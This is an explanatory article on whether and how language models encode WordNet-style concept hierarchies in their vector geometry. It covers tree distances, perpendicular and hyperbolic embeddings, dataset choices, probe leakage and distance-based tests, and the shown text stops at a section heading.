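# Hyperbolic and hierarchical geometry of concept taxonomies in language models

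## Taxonomies, tree distances and two ways to fit a tree into a vector space

A taxonomy is a set of concepts ordered from general to specific by the is-a relation. Every owl is a bird, for example, and all birds are animals, which are in turn organisms. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. Developers do not normally give it a taxonomy. Inside the network, words correspond to vectors (long lists of numbers), which have lengths, angles and distances between them. Researchers have asked whether this geometry follows the taxonomy, so that the position of *owl* relative to *bird*, *animal* and *flower* reflects the place of owls among living things.

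Testing that requires knowing what shape a taxonomy has and what a vector space containing that shape would look like. A taxonomy is roughly a tree, and trees fit badly into ordinary space. Two constructions get around this problem, and much of the experimental work tests for signs of one or the other.

### WordNet and tree distance

Experiments usually take their taxonomy from WordNet, an English dictionary that George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton began building by hand in 1985. Its units are synsets, groups of synonyms that each stand for one concept. Words would make poor units because many have several meanings, and so belong to several synsets. For example, *mouse* can mean the rodent or the device that moves a cursor (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Word Senses and WordNet*). Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, put the share of words in the database with more than one meaning at about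 17%.

Each noun synset has a pointer to its hypernym, the more general concept above it. The lower concept is a hyponym of the upper one. Adjacent concepts are also called parent and child, and concepts any number of links apart are called ancestor and descendant. One of Miller's chains runs from sugar maple to maple to tree to plant. The relation is transitive, so sugar maple is also a hyponym of plant, even though no pointer joins the two directly.

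Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, work through an example with seven concepts, small enough to check by hand:

```
organism
├── plant
│   ├── flower
│   └── tree
└── animal
    ├── bird
    └── fish
```

The depth of a concept is the number of links between it and the root, which here is organism. So organism has depth 0, plant and animal have depth 1, and the other four have depth 2. The tree distance between two concepts is the number of links on the path that joins them. That path climbs from one concept to the lowest ancestor the two have in common and then descends to the other, which gives the formula

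d(x, y) = depth(x) + depth(y) − 2 × depth(lowest common ancestor of x and y).

Bird and fish share the ancestor animal, at depth 1, so their distance is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. Bird and plant share only organism, at depth 0, so their distance is 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. Bird and flower are 4 apart, the largest distance in this tree.

In the full WordNet, vertebrate and chordate come between mammal and animal, so three links separate two concepts that most people would consider closely related. Links therefore don't all represent the same difference in meaning, and tree distance depends partly on how many intermediate concepts the lexicographers chose to include. According to the documentation of Wn, a Python library for databases of this type, nearly all English nouns descend from a single root, but verbs form many smaller hierarchies with no common root, so tree distance is undefined between verbs from different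 hierarchies.

Even the nouns do not strictly form a tree, because a synset can have more than one parent. In NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, a search upwards from *dog* reaches *animal* by two routes. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) counted these cases. Only 2,213 of 82,115 nouns have more than one parent, but everything below such a noun also has multiple routes upwards, so about a quarter of all nouns have more than one route to the root. One noun has twelve, with depths ranging from 8 to 13. The formula above then has no single answer until someone picks a rule. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* documents one such rule, a similarity score based on the shortest path; a researcher can also keep only one parent for each noun. Lexicographers also make mistakes, so a model whose geometry departs from WordNet is not necessarily wrong about the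 world. McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues (2019) released an open-source successor to the Princeton database that corrects many errors in earlier versions.

### Hidden states and unembedding vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state or activation, which depends on the surrounding text. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 sentences containing the word *die* through BERT, a language model from Google, and plotted the word's hidden states. The points formed well-separated clusters for three of its meanings.

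An unembedding vector, by contrast, is the same in every context. The model has one for each token in its vocabulary and uses it at the last step, to score that token as the next output. Write λ(x) for the final-layer hidden state at the end of a text x, and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the probability of y as

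P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The dot product λ(x) · γ(y) grows as the hidden state points more nearly in the direction of γ(y), so the model moves probability towards a token by turning its hidden state that way. Since each token has only one unembedding vector, both meanings of *mouse* have to share it.

### Distances without coordinates

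A taxonomy specifies how many links separate two concepts, such as two between bird and fish and three between bird and plant, but it doesn't give either concept a position. If a model encodes the tree only in relative distances, the tree is represented by pairs of vectors (21 pairs for seven concepts), and no single coordinate has to stand for "animal". Rotating, reflecting or translating all the points together leaves the distances unchanged, so two models could have the same 21 distances without sharing any coordinates.

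The best-known case comes from grammar. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning compared BERT's hidden states with parse trees, in which links join each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, condenses their finding to

‖Mt₁ − Mt₂‖² ≈ d(1, 2).

Here t₁ and t₂ are the hidden states of two words in the same sentence, d(1, 2) is their distance in the parse tree, and M is a single linear map used for all sentences. The formula depends only on differences between vectors. Hewitt and Manning found the square empirically and could not explain it.

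Distances also leave out direction, which matters more for taxonomies than for grammar. The is-a relation runs one way: every bird is an animal, but not every animal is a bird. Distance is symmetric, so the chain organism, animal, bird has the same distances as its reverse, and distances alone cannot determine which end is the general one. Determining that requires a reference point. The obvious candidate in a vector space is the origin, in which case a vector's norm (its length) might represent depth.

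The choice of origin for unembedding vectors affects their norms but not the model's predictions. Adding the same vector c to every γ(y) multiplies every exponential in the formula for P(y | x) by the same factor, exp(λ(x) · c), which cancels. Park and colleagues note that the predictions also stay the same under any invertible linear map of the unembedding vectors, as long as the hidden states undergo the compensating map. Such a map can change distances and angles too. Any claim about the geometry of unembedding vectors therefore depends on a choice of coordinates that the model's predictions do not determine.

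### Why a branching tree does not fit

Straight-line distances between vectors cannot equal the tree distances if any node has three or more neighbours. In the small tree, animal is such a node: it is one link from organism, bird and fish, which are two links from each other.

We label the four vectors O, A, B and F. B and F must be 2 apart, and A must be 1 from each of them. In Euclidean space, only the midpoint of the segment from B to F meets that condition. By the same reasoning, A is also the midpoint of the segment from B to O. Going straight from B to A and then one more unit therefore leads to both F and O, so organism and fish occupy the same point, although the tree puts them 2 apart. This proof holds in any number of dimensions. Coenen and colleagues give a version of the argument for a root with three children and conclude that only unbranched chains keep their distances exactly.

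With A at the centre and three neighbours at distance 1, the best arrangement spreads the neighbours 120 degrees apart, which puts them √3 ≈ 1.73 from each other instead of 2. The error gets worse with more neighbours. Among k points at distance 1 from a centre, at least one pair is no further apart than √(2 + 2/(k − 1)), which is 1.49 for ten points and falls towards √2 ≈ 1.41 as k grows.

The square of this limit, √2, is 2, the required tree distance, which suggests using squared distances. Coenen and colleagues proved that for every power p below 2, some tree cannot be represented by vectors whose distances, raised to the power p, equal the tree distances. Every tree can be represented this way at p = 2, so the square in Hewitt and Manning's result is the smallest power that works for all trees. Powers above 2 also work, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple description of the resulting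 geometry.

### Perpendicular links

The construction behind the theorem puts the root at the origin and gives each link a unit vector perpendicular to those of all other links. Each node's vector is the sum of the unit vectors for the links between it and the root.

The small tree has six links, so it needs six dimensions. Let e₁ be the link down to plant, e₂ to animal, e₃ to flower, e₄ to tree, e₅ to bird and e₆ to fish.

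| Concept | Sum of links | Coordinates | Squared norm | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | none | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| plant | e₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| animal | e₂ | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| bird | e₂ + e₅ | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| fish | e₂ + e₆ | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting fish from bird cancels their shared link e₂ and leaves e₅ − e₆. By Pythagoras, its squared length is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the tree distance between them. Bird and plant share no link, so their difference is e₂ + e₅ − e₁, with squared length 3, which is again the tree distance.

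This works in general. For any two vectors, ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x · y. In this embedding, ‖x‖² is the depth of x, because each link above x contributes 1. The dot product x · y is the number of links that x and y share, which is the depth of their lowest common ancestor. The squared distance is therefore the depth of x plus the depth of y minus twice the depth of their lowest common ancestor, which is the formula for tree distance.

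In this construction, the vector that a child concept adds to its parent is orthogonal to the parent's vector. For example, bird adds e₅ to animal, and e₅ is orthogonal to e₂, the vector for animal. Park and colleagues instead derive the same orthogonality from how a concept's vector should affect a model's predictions, and they tested it on real models.

Some of these properties change when the origin moves. Subtracting bird's vector from all seven vectors puts the origin at bird and leaves every squared distance unchanged. But bird, one of the deepest concepts, now has norm 0, while organism has norm √2. The vector for animal becomes −e₅, and the step from animal to bird is still e₅, so their dot product is −1 and they are no longer orthogonal. Evidence from norms or parent–child angles therefore depends on the chosen origin as well as on the tree.

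Exact perpendicularity also requires many dimensions. A tree with n nodes needs n − 1, so WordNet's 82,115 nouns would need 82,114. The vectors of Gemma 2B, the small Google model that Nava and Wyart examined, have 2,048. Coenen and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer dimensions, in which each link gets a random vector of length close to 1. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so squared distance is still close to tree distance. For Gaussian link vectors in D dimensions, the squared distance between two nodes m links apart has an expected value of m and a standard deviation of m√(2/D). (The printed theorem gives a different expression for the standard deviation, which includes an undefined symbol. The one here follows from the chi-squared distribution.) At D = 2,048, the standard deviation is 1/32 of the expected value, or about 3%. The squared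 distance is 2 give or take 0.06 for bird and fish, and 40 give or take 1.25 for two nouns 40 links apart, so the standard deviation for the nouns is more than one link.

The random version also has the advantage of needing only local information. Placing a child means adding a new random vector to its parent's vector, without using the rest of the tree. This makes it easier to imagine a network learning such a layout through ordinary training. However, near-orthogonality is weak evidence of this layout on its own, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway.

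Real hidden states match the ideal only loosely, at least for grammar. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's linear map to BERT and measured the squared length of single grammatical links, which would always be 1 in the ideal case. They found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of link. They took this variation to be systematic and a sign that BERT's geometry contains more than the parse tree.

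### Hyperbolic space

The other way to fit a tree is to change the space and keep the distance unsquared. Trees are hard to fit into flat space partly because the number of nodes can grow exponentially with depth. If every node has two children, there are 1,024 nodes at depth 10 and over a million at depth 20. The circumference of a flat circle grows only in proportion to its radius, so if each generation is placed one step further out on a flat sheet, the deeper generations crowd together. Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, which means that it bends like a saddle at every point, and the circumference of a circle in it grows roughly exponentially with the radius. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, a circle of radius r has circumference 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2. At radius 10 that is about 69,200, compared with about 63 for a flat circle.

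To compute with such a space one needs coordinates, and the Poincaré ball is a common choice. It consists of all points whose ordinary norm is less than 1. Distance in the ball is

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) ),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The two factors in the denominator do the work. Near the centre they are close to 1 and hardly matter. Near the rim they are close to 0, and the distance becomes very large.

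For the centre and a point at Euclidean distance 0.1 from it, the fraction in the distance formula is 2 × 0.01 / (1 × 0.99) = 0.0202, so the hyperbolic distance is arcosh(1.0202) = 0.20. For two points that are also 0.1 apart but both have norm 0.95, each factor in the denominator is 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975, the fraction is 0.02 / 0.0095 = 2.10, and the hyperbolic distance is arcosh(3.10) = 1.80. The same Euclidean distance is therefore nine times as long in hyperbolic terms near the rim, and the rim itself is infinitely far from any point inside.

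The node with three neighbours fits better in hyperbolic space. With animal at the centre and organism, bird and fish 120 degrees apart at norm 0.99, each neighbour is 5.29 from the centre in hyperbolic distance, and each pair of neighbours is 10.30 apart. In the tree, the distance between two neighbours is exactly 2 times their distance from animal. The ratio here is 1.95, compared with 1.73 in flat space. It can't reach 2, because two points in hyperbolic space also have only one midpoint, so the earlier proof still applies. But the distance between neighbours stays about 0.29 short of twice their distance from the centre however far out they are, so the relative error approaches zero as the links get longer. The shortest path between two points near the rim bends inwards and passes close to the centre, much as the path between two leaves of a tree goes through a common ancestor.

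In the ball, a whole taxonomy has its root at the centre and its most specific concepts near the rim, so norm increases with depth, as it does with perpendicular links. But distance scales differently. With perpendicular links, flower is twice as many links from bird as fish is, but only √2 times as far away. In the ball, it can be close to twice as far. Hyperbolic probes test for this kind of layout by mapping a model's hidden states into a hyperbolic space.

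### Vectors trained to fit WordNet

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, embedded WordNet's 82,115 nouns in the Poincaré ball. They started each noun at a random point near the centre, then used all 743,241 ancestor–descendant pairs to adjust the points so that paired nouns ended up closer together than randomly drawn unpaired ones. The distance is symmetric, so it did not indicate which noun in a pair was more general. Training still gave more general nouns smaller norms, because a very general noun has to be near many others and the centre is where that is possible.

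Nickel and Kiela ranked each true pair by distance against the unrelated nouns, so a perfect mean rank is 1. With five numbers per noun, the Poincaré vectors had a mean rank of 4.9. Euclidean vectors had a mean rank of 3,542 with five numbers and 1,157 with 200. On pairs held back from training, the Poincaré vectors scored 5.7 with five numbers, while the Euclidean vectors scored 3,311 with five and 81.5 with 200. Nickel and Kiela also used the norms, combining them with distance to score the degree to which one noun is a type of another. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with a standard set of ratings for 2,163 noun pairs, compared with 0.39 for the Euclidean vectors.

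The Euclidean figures are fairly strong evidence against flat space in few dimensions. They do not contradict the perpendicular-link theorem, which uses 82,114 dimensions. The theorem also concerns tree distances, while Nickel and Kiela's score treats every ancestor as related and everything else as unrelated, however many links lie between. In the small tree, bird is two links from organism, its ancestor, and two from fish, which is not an ancestor, so even a perfect copy of the tree distances would not rank organism above fish.

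Nickel and Kiela trained their vectors on a list of is-a pairs from WordNet, using no text and no language model. Their result shows that a small hyperbolic space can hold a large taxonomy, but it leaves open whether a network that learns from text would arrange its vectors this way without being trained to. Nava and Wyart also distinguish algorithms that push vectors into a hierarchy from the hierarchy that language models form by themselves.

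Other geometries also fit WordNet, which is a further reason for caution. Anabalón and colleagues placed the same 82,115 nouns, after reducing each to a single line of ancestors, in the flat three-dimensional spacetime of special relativity. An ancestor lies in its descendant's past, and they report recovering every line of ancestors without error after about eight hours on a desktop processor. A good fit to WordNet does not show that language models store concepts in the same geometry, whether that is spacetime or the hyperbolic space of Nickel and Kiela's vectors. Only measurements on the models' own vectors can show that.

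## Choosing the concepts and extracting a vector for each

Measuring a model's own vectors requires a list of concepts, a tree distance for each pair and one vector per concept. Researchers choose how to get these, and some choices can create or hide tree-like geometry by themselves.

### Turning WordNet into a tree

Nava and Wyart give every noun synset a single parent, the one with the longest route up to the root, and break ties by taking the parent whose name comes first alphabetically. This can greatly change the distance between two concepts. For example, WordNet lists two parents for dog, canine and domestic animal. The route from dog to animal takes seven links through canine (via carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate) but only two through domestic animal. The longest-route rule therefore keeps only canine as dog's parent, whereas a shortest-path rule would keep domestic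 animal. As a result, dog is eight links from domestic animal instead of one.

Each synset then needs a word to represent it. Nava and Wyart require the word to be a single token in Gemma's vocabulary, which excludes names such as *aquatic vertebrate*, and to occur in the Wikipedia text that they use for co-occurrence counts. This leaves 17,566 words. To handle ambiguity, they score a word for each of its senses by the fraction of its occurrences that WordNet counts in that sense, so a word with 8 of its 10 occurrences in one sense scores 0.8 for that sense. They give each synset its highest-scoring word and drop synsets without a uniquely preferred word, which leaves 11,735 synsets, each with its own word. But they mention no minimum score, so a word may represent one sense even though writers often use it in another, and its unembedding vector will mix the two.

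Removing synsets leaves gaps in the tree. Nava and Wyart close them by contraction, which attaches each remaining concept to its nearest remaining ancestor. Their seven-concept example, with bird and fish directly under animal, is what contraction produces when chordate, vertebrate and aquatic vertebrate are missing:

| Pair | Links in WordNet | Links after contraction |
|---|---|---|
| animal, bird | 3 | 1 |
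| animal, fish | 4 | 1 |
| bird, fish | 3 | 2 |

In WordNet, bird is as far from animal as it is from fish. After contraction, it is twice as far from fish as from animal, so no set of vectors can match both sets of distances. Contraction never lengthens the path between two remaining concepts, but it shortens some paths much more than others. Which paths it shortens most depends partly on which words are single tokens in one model's vocabulary.

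Park and colleagues change the graph less. They merge a parent with its child if the parent has only one child. If a synset has several parents, they use one of them in parent-child comparisons.

### A concept's own name or all the words beneath it

Nava and Wyart represent the concept *animal* by the vector for the word "animal". Park and colleagues represent it by all the words beneath it in WordNet, such as "dog", and combine their vectors into one concept vector. They add plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to these words, and keep only synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

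This lets them include aquatic vertebrate, which has no single-token name but has many fish names beneath it. It also excludes narrow concepts, but because *dog*, *dogs*, *Dog* and *Dogs* count as four words, 13 nouns could be enough to meet the threshold.

A vector extracted from a single name reflects how people use that word. *Mammal*, for example, is more common in biology texts than in stories about dogs. Combining many words beneath a concept reduces this effect, but it also builds part of the hierarchy into the vectors, because every word beneath *mammal* is also beneath *animal*.

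To see the size of the effect, suppose every word has a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and a concept's vector is the mean of its words' vectors. If a child concept has n words and its parent has N, including those n, the cosine between their vectors is √(n/N). With 50 words out of 200, the cosine is 0.5, even though the word vectors contain no information about meaning. Two siblings with no words in common have a cosine of 0. Broader concepts also get shorter vectors, because the mean of n such word vectors has length 1/√n.

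Park and colleagues saw the same pattern when they shuffled Gemma's vectors among the words. Parents and children were still similar, but siblings no longer were. The similarity between mammal and bird in the unshuffled model is therefore better evidence than the similarity between mammal and animal.

For one of their tests, they reduced the overlap by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. The parent's sample then contains, on average, 70% of the child's sample. In the example above, this lowers the cosine from 0.5 to about 0.35, so a test based on similarity would still pick up some of the built-in hierarchy.

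### Unembedding vectors or hidden states

Extracting unembedding vectors requires no prompt or choice of layer, so anyone with the model can reproduce them exactly. Park et al. and Nava and Wyart both whiten these vectors before using them, applying a linear change of coordinates that gives the vectors equal spread in every direction. However, unembedding vectors cover only single tokens and only the model's last step.

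Hidden states can represent longer names, such as *Babe Ruth*, which Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) study in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For the child in each pair, they take the hidden state at the name's last token, which can draw on the whole name because the models process text from left to right. For the parent, they average the hidden states of all its tokens. An average includes states from before the name is complete, and the state at *Babe* is the same whether or not *Ruth* follows.

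The text around a concept's name also affects its hidden state. As a check on their main results, Nava and Wyart gave two models bare names such as "Sea Turtle" and took the hidden state from the middle layer (layer 9 in Gemma 2B and layer 8 in Llama 3.2 1B). The hierarchy was still detectable, but the signal was much weaker than in the unembedding vectors. They deliberately did not tune the layer or the prompt, so it is hard to tell whether hidden states contain less of the taxonomy or another layer would have shown more.

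In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used real sentences from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word, so each vector belongs to a known sense. They extracted hidden states for 68,228 noun tokens covering 10,409 synsets. They discarded pairs of words from the same sentence, since a probe might use their joint appearance as a shortcut.

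Sakata and colleagues searched for the best layers to use. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they chose layer 12 for the child and layer 21 for the parent. In Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers, they chose layer 25 for the child and layer 28 for the parent. They report results at the best-scoring settings, which somewhat inflates the scores unless the search used separate data.

Their standard prompt puts five solved multiple-choice questions before the child concept, so the child's hidden state can reflect the parent names in those examples as well as what the model knows about the child. They also tried plain sentences of the form "X is a Y". For organisms in Llama 3.1 8B, this raised their method's accuracy at identifying the right parent only from 0.72 to 0.78, but it raised the share of hidden-state edits that shifted the model's answer as intended from 0.57 to 0.80. Two studies could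 therefore differ this much in how often their edits succeed just because they used different prompts.

### Keeping only facts that the model knows

If a model has not learned that a dolphin is a mammal, we can't expect its vectors for the two concepts to reflect that relation. This is a practical concern, at least for older models. Hanna and Mareček found in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* that BERT named the right hypernym at most 57% of the time, even in a setting where every answer was guessable.

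Sakata and colleagues keep only the parent–child pairs that a model gets right in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves 25,037 of 27,971 places at the most specific level of their location data, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics. Their published prompt offers five options, so a model that guesses would still get about one in five unknown pairs right.

Filtering also changes what the experiment measures. On filtered data, a good score means that facts the model can output also appear in its geometry, not that it has the whole taxonomy. Because filtering keeps a different set of facts for each model, scores for different models are comparable only on the facts they share, so Sakata and colleagues compare their models on those.

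### Three datasets

| | Park and colleagues | Sakata and colleagues | Nava and Wyart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | WordNet nouns and verbs | five separate domains | WordNet nouns |
| Size | 593 noun and 364 verb synsets | see the next table | up to 5,000 trees of 15 concepts for each root |
| A concept is | all words beneath it | its name, of any length | its name, one token |
| Main vectors | unembedding vectors | hidden states | unembedding vectors |
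| Split | 70% of each concept's words for fitting, 30% for testing | by top-level subtree | none |

Each domain that Sakata and colleagues use has a single root at depth 0. Below the root, the numbers of concepts before filtering are:

| Domain | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 5 | 22 | 263 | 27,971 |
| Research topics | 4 | 25 | 219 | 4,464 |
| Persons | 6 | 35 | 224 | – |
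| Organisations | 6 | 21 | 235 | – |
| Organisms | 6 | 87 | 461 | – |

About 99% of the locations are at depth 4. Sakata and colleagues average their scores across depths so that these locations do not dominate the result, but the averages then depend heavily on the upper levels, which contain few locations.

Some of these hierarchies are not strict taxonomies, in which each item is a kind of its parent. Osaka is part of Japan, and Babe Ruth is an individual baseball player. The organism data come closest to WordNet, but they are Park and colleagues' data rearranged into the biological classification, so the two studies are not fully independent on that domain. For persons and organisations, Sakata and colleagues had GPT-5 propose names and kept those that exist in Wikidata, a public database. This probably favours names that language models know well.

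Nava and Wyart's trees are perfectly regular, because their theory requires symmetry. Each has a root, two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. To sample evenly from all such trees, they count how many fit under each concept. Write N(u, L) for the number of trees of depth L with root u. Then N(u, 0) = 1, and

N(u, L) = Σ N(v, L − 1) × N(w, L − 1),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different children v and w of u. If a concept has three children with 1, 2 and 3 possible trees under them, the pairs contribute 2, 3 and 6 trees, 11 in total. The sampler picks the last pair with probability 6/11, which makes each of the 11 trees equally likely. Picking pairs at random would over-represent trees from sparse branches.

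Only 21 concepts have enough single-token descendants to serve as the root of such a tree. With trees of depth 2, which need seven concepts, the number rises to 144. Trees under the same root share many words, so 5,000 of them provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent trees would. The trees also leave out the irregular branching of the real taxonomy.

### Why whole subtrees should be held out

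A probe has to be tested on data that was not used to train it. Setting aside pairs of concepts at random may not be enough, because in a tree the remaining pairs can reveal the distances being tested. Suppose bird–fish is the test pair in the small tree, and training included animal–bird and animal–fish, both at distance 1. Two different concepts that are each one link from animal must be 2 apart, so a probe that has only learned where to put bird and fish relative to animal will get the test pair right.

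Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of such lexical leakage (the reuse of training words in the test) in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. They trained a small neural network on BERT's hidden states to decide whether two words stand in the is-a relation. According to Cao and colleagues, accuracy was above 0.90 when the more specific word of each test pair had also appeared in training, but below 0.60, close to chance, when neither word had. Ambiguity does not explain the drop, because the 576 pairs in the study contained only words with a single meaning. BERT is an old model, so its low score is weak evidence about current models, but the gap of at least 0.30 shows that a high probe score can come largely from familiar words.

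Cao and colleagues avoid this by dividing the dictionary forms of words into training and test groups, so *body* and *bodies* always end up in the same group. They discard every pair with one word in each group. Park and colleagues describe no such safeguard, so they could have fitted the vector for mammal using *dog* and tested it on *dogs*. Their split shows that a concept vector extends to other members of the same concept, including some that are nearly the same as words used to fit it.

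Testing a probe on words absent from its training set may not show that it generalizes. If training includes *robin* and *owl* and the test includes *sparrow*, the vector for *sparrow* is probably close to the other two. A probe that places *robin* at the right distance from *fish* will then do the same for *sparrow*, even if it captures nothing general about how the model represents hierarchy.

The remedy is to hold out a whole subtree. In the small tree, a researcher could train on organism, plant, flower and tree, and test on animal, bird and fish. That leaves 6 training pairs and 3 test pairs. The other 12 of the 21 pairs are lost because each has one concept in the training set and one in the test set. The same applies to a full taxonomy. Sakata and colleagues do this with their location data, training on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on places in Asia and Africa.

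Some of the earlier choices can put the same concept or word on both sides of the split. A concept with two parents may belong to both sides, so the researcher has to convert the taxonomy to a tree before splitting it. An ambiguous word such as *mouse* can also appear on both sides. And if a concept vector combines all the words beneath a concept, the vector for organism includes the held-out animal words unless the researcher removes them first.

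Success on a held-out subtree is strong evidence that the probe has found something general. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model might represent animals and plants as equally good trees but in different directions, and a probe trained on one would then miss the other.

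## Testing for a tree from distances alone

A researcher can compare the distances between concept vectors with the distances in the taxonomy without training anything. This removes the risk that a probe learns the taxonomy from its training data. But the distances between vectors depend on every coordinate, so if only a few of the 2,048 coordinates in a Gemma vector encode the taxonomy, the others add noise.

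### Comparing two tables of distances

The small tree has 21 tree distances, and its seven vectors have 21 distances between them. Rank correlation measures how well the two lists agree on which pairs are closer. The researcher ranks each list from smallest to largest, gives tied distances their average rank, and correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match exactly and near 0 if they are unrelated.

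Rank correlation suits this problem because squaring the distances does not change their order. The perpendicular-link layout and the hyperbolic one both give a high rank correlation, so the measure can detect either but does little to distinguish them.

The 21 distances are not independent, because each concept appears in six of them. If the vector for fish is unusually long, for example, all six of its distances are likely to grow. An ordinary significance test would count these as six separate observations and overstate the evidence. The usual remedy is a Mantel test, which randomly reassigns the seven names to the vectors and recomputes the correlation, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven names, and 8 of them leave every tree distance unchanged (for example, by swapping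 bird with fish, or the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch). So even a perfect match has a p-value of 8/5,040, or about 0.0016.

A low p-value rules out only the possibility that the names are unrelated to the geometry. Suppose a model only separates plants from animals. Without organism, the remaining six concepts form two groups of three, where all pairs within a group are the same distance apart and all pairs across groups are a larger distance apart. The rank correlation with the tree is still 0.84, although nothing in these vectors distinguishes animal from bird or fish. One shuffle in ten reproduces this split by chance with six concepts, but only one in 92,378 does with twenty concepts in two groups of ten, so a single broad division can produce a tiny p-value.

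One can look for finer structure by shuffling names only within branches, so that plants swap with plants and animals with animals. In the two-group example, every such shuffle gives the same 0.84, so the p-value is 1.

### Building a tree from the distances

Clustering builds a tree from the vectors, and the researcher then compares that tree with the taxonomy. The usual procedure starts with each concept in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups. Single linkage defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their closest members, while complete linkage uses their furthest members.

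With exact tree distances for flower, tree, bird and fish, both rules give the right answer. Flower joins tree and bird joins fish at distance 2, and the two groups join at distance 4. But if the researcher includes all seven concepts, single linkage merges everything at distance 1, because every concept is one link from some other concept. Bird and flower are four links apart, but a chain of single links connects them. Murtagh (2018), in *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit*, calls this the "friends of friends" effect.

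The deeper problem is that these methods fit a special kind of tree distance, called an ultrametric. As *HyperAid* (2022) explains, an ultrametric's tree has every item at the end of a branch, and all the ends are equally far from the root. A taxonomy also has concepts at its branching points, such as animal. It is therefore safer to cluster only the most specific concepts, such as bird and fish, and to treat the group they form as animal.

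A researcher can compare the two trees by the groups they contain. Cutting any link divides a tree's leaves into two sets, which *HyperAid* calls clans, and the score is the share of the taxonomy's clans that the clustered tree also has. Extra clans in the clustered tree matter less, because clustering merges two groups at a time and must create intermediate groups wherever a WordNet concept has more than two children.

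Clustering also produces a tree from any input, including random vectors. Four items can pair off in only three ways, so chance gives the right pairing a third of the time. Eight items, the number at the bottom of each of Nava and Wyart's trees, can form 10,395 two-way branching trees, even ignoring the position of the root. A complete match by luck is very unlikely, but partial matches are common, and shuffling the names, as before, gives a baseline for them.

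### Four-point hyperbolicity

The third test needs no taxonomy at all, because it measures whether the distances fit any tree. Four points can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, one adds the distances within the two pairs, which gives three sums. Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, define the hyperbolicity of the four points as

δ = ½ × (largest sum − middle sum).

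| Four points | Three sums | δ | δ divided by the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower, tree, bird, fish (tree distances) | 4, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| corners of a square with side 1 | 2, 2, 2.828 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| four points, all 1 apart | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

For the four concepts, pairing flower with tree and bird with fish gives 2 + 2 = 4. Each of the other two pairings gives 4 + 4 = 8, because both paths cross from plant to animal. The two largest sums are equal for any four points in any tree, so δ is 0. In the square, the two diagonals add up to 2√2 ≈ 2.828 and each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2, so δ is half the difference, or about 0.414. Dividing δ by the largest distance, the diagonal √2, makes the result independent of scale.

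The four equidistant points also fit a tree. The tree is a star with four arms of length ½, and it has no groups or intermediate levels. A score of 0 can therefore occur when there is a rich hierarchy or when there is no hierarchy at all.

An exact copy of a taxonomy can also have a δ slightly above 0. Plant, organism, animal and bird form a chain with tree sums of 2, 4 and 4. In the perpendicular-link layout each distance is the square root of the tree distance, so the sums become 2, 2.732 and 2.828, and δ is 0.048. A researcher looking for that layout should square the distances first, which returns δ to 0.

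The standard definition takes the largest δ among all groups of four vectors, so a few exceptions can make it large. In *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012), adding some random links among the leaves of a tree-like graph was very likely to raise δ to the scale of the whole graph's diameter. *Poincaré GloVe* (Tifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea, 2018) used the average δ instead, because the largest value is a poor guide to the space as a whole.

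In *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz*, Chatterjee and Sloman (2019) proved that data with a small enough average δ are close to a tree on average. But a low average δ does not guarantee other tree-like properties. Triangles in a tree have no width because their sides run along each other, yet Gilbert and Yim constructed graphs whose average δ goes to 0 as the graphs grow, while their average triangle keeps getting wider.

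### Why noise can pass for a tree

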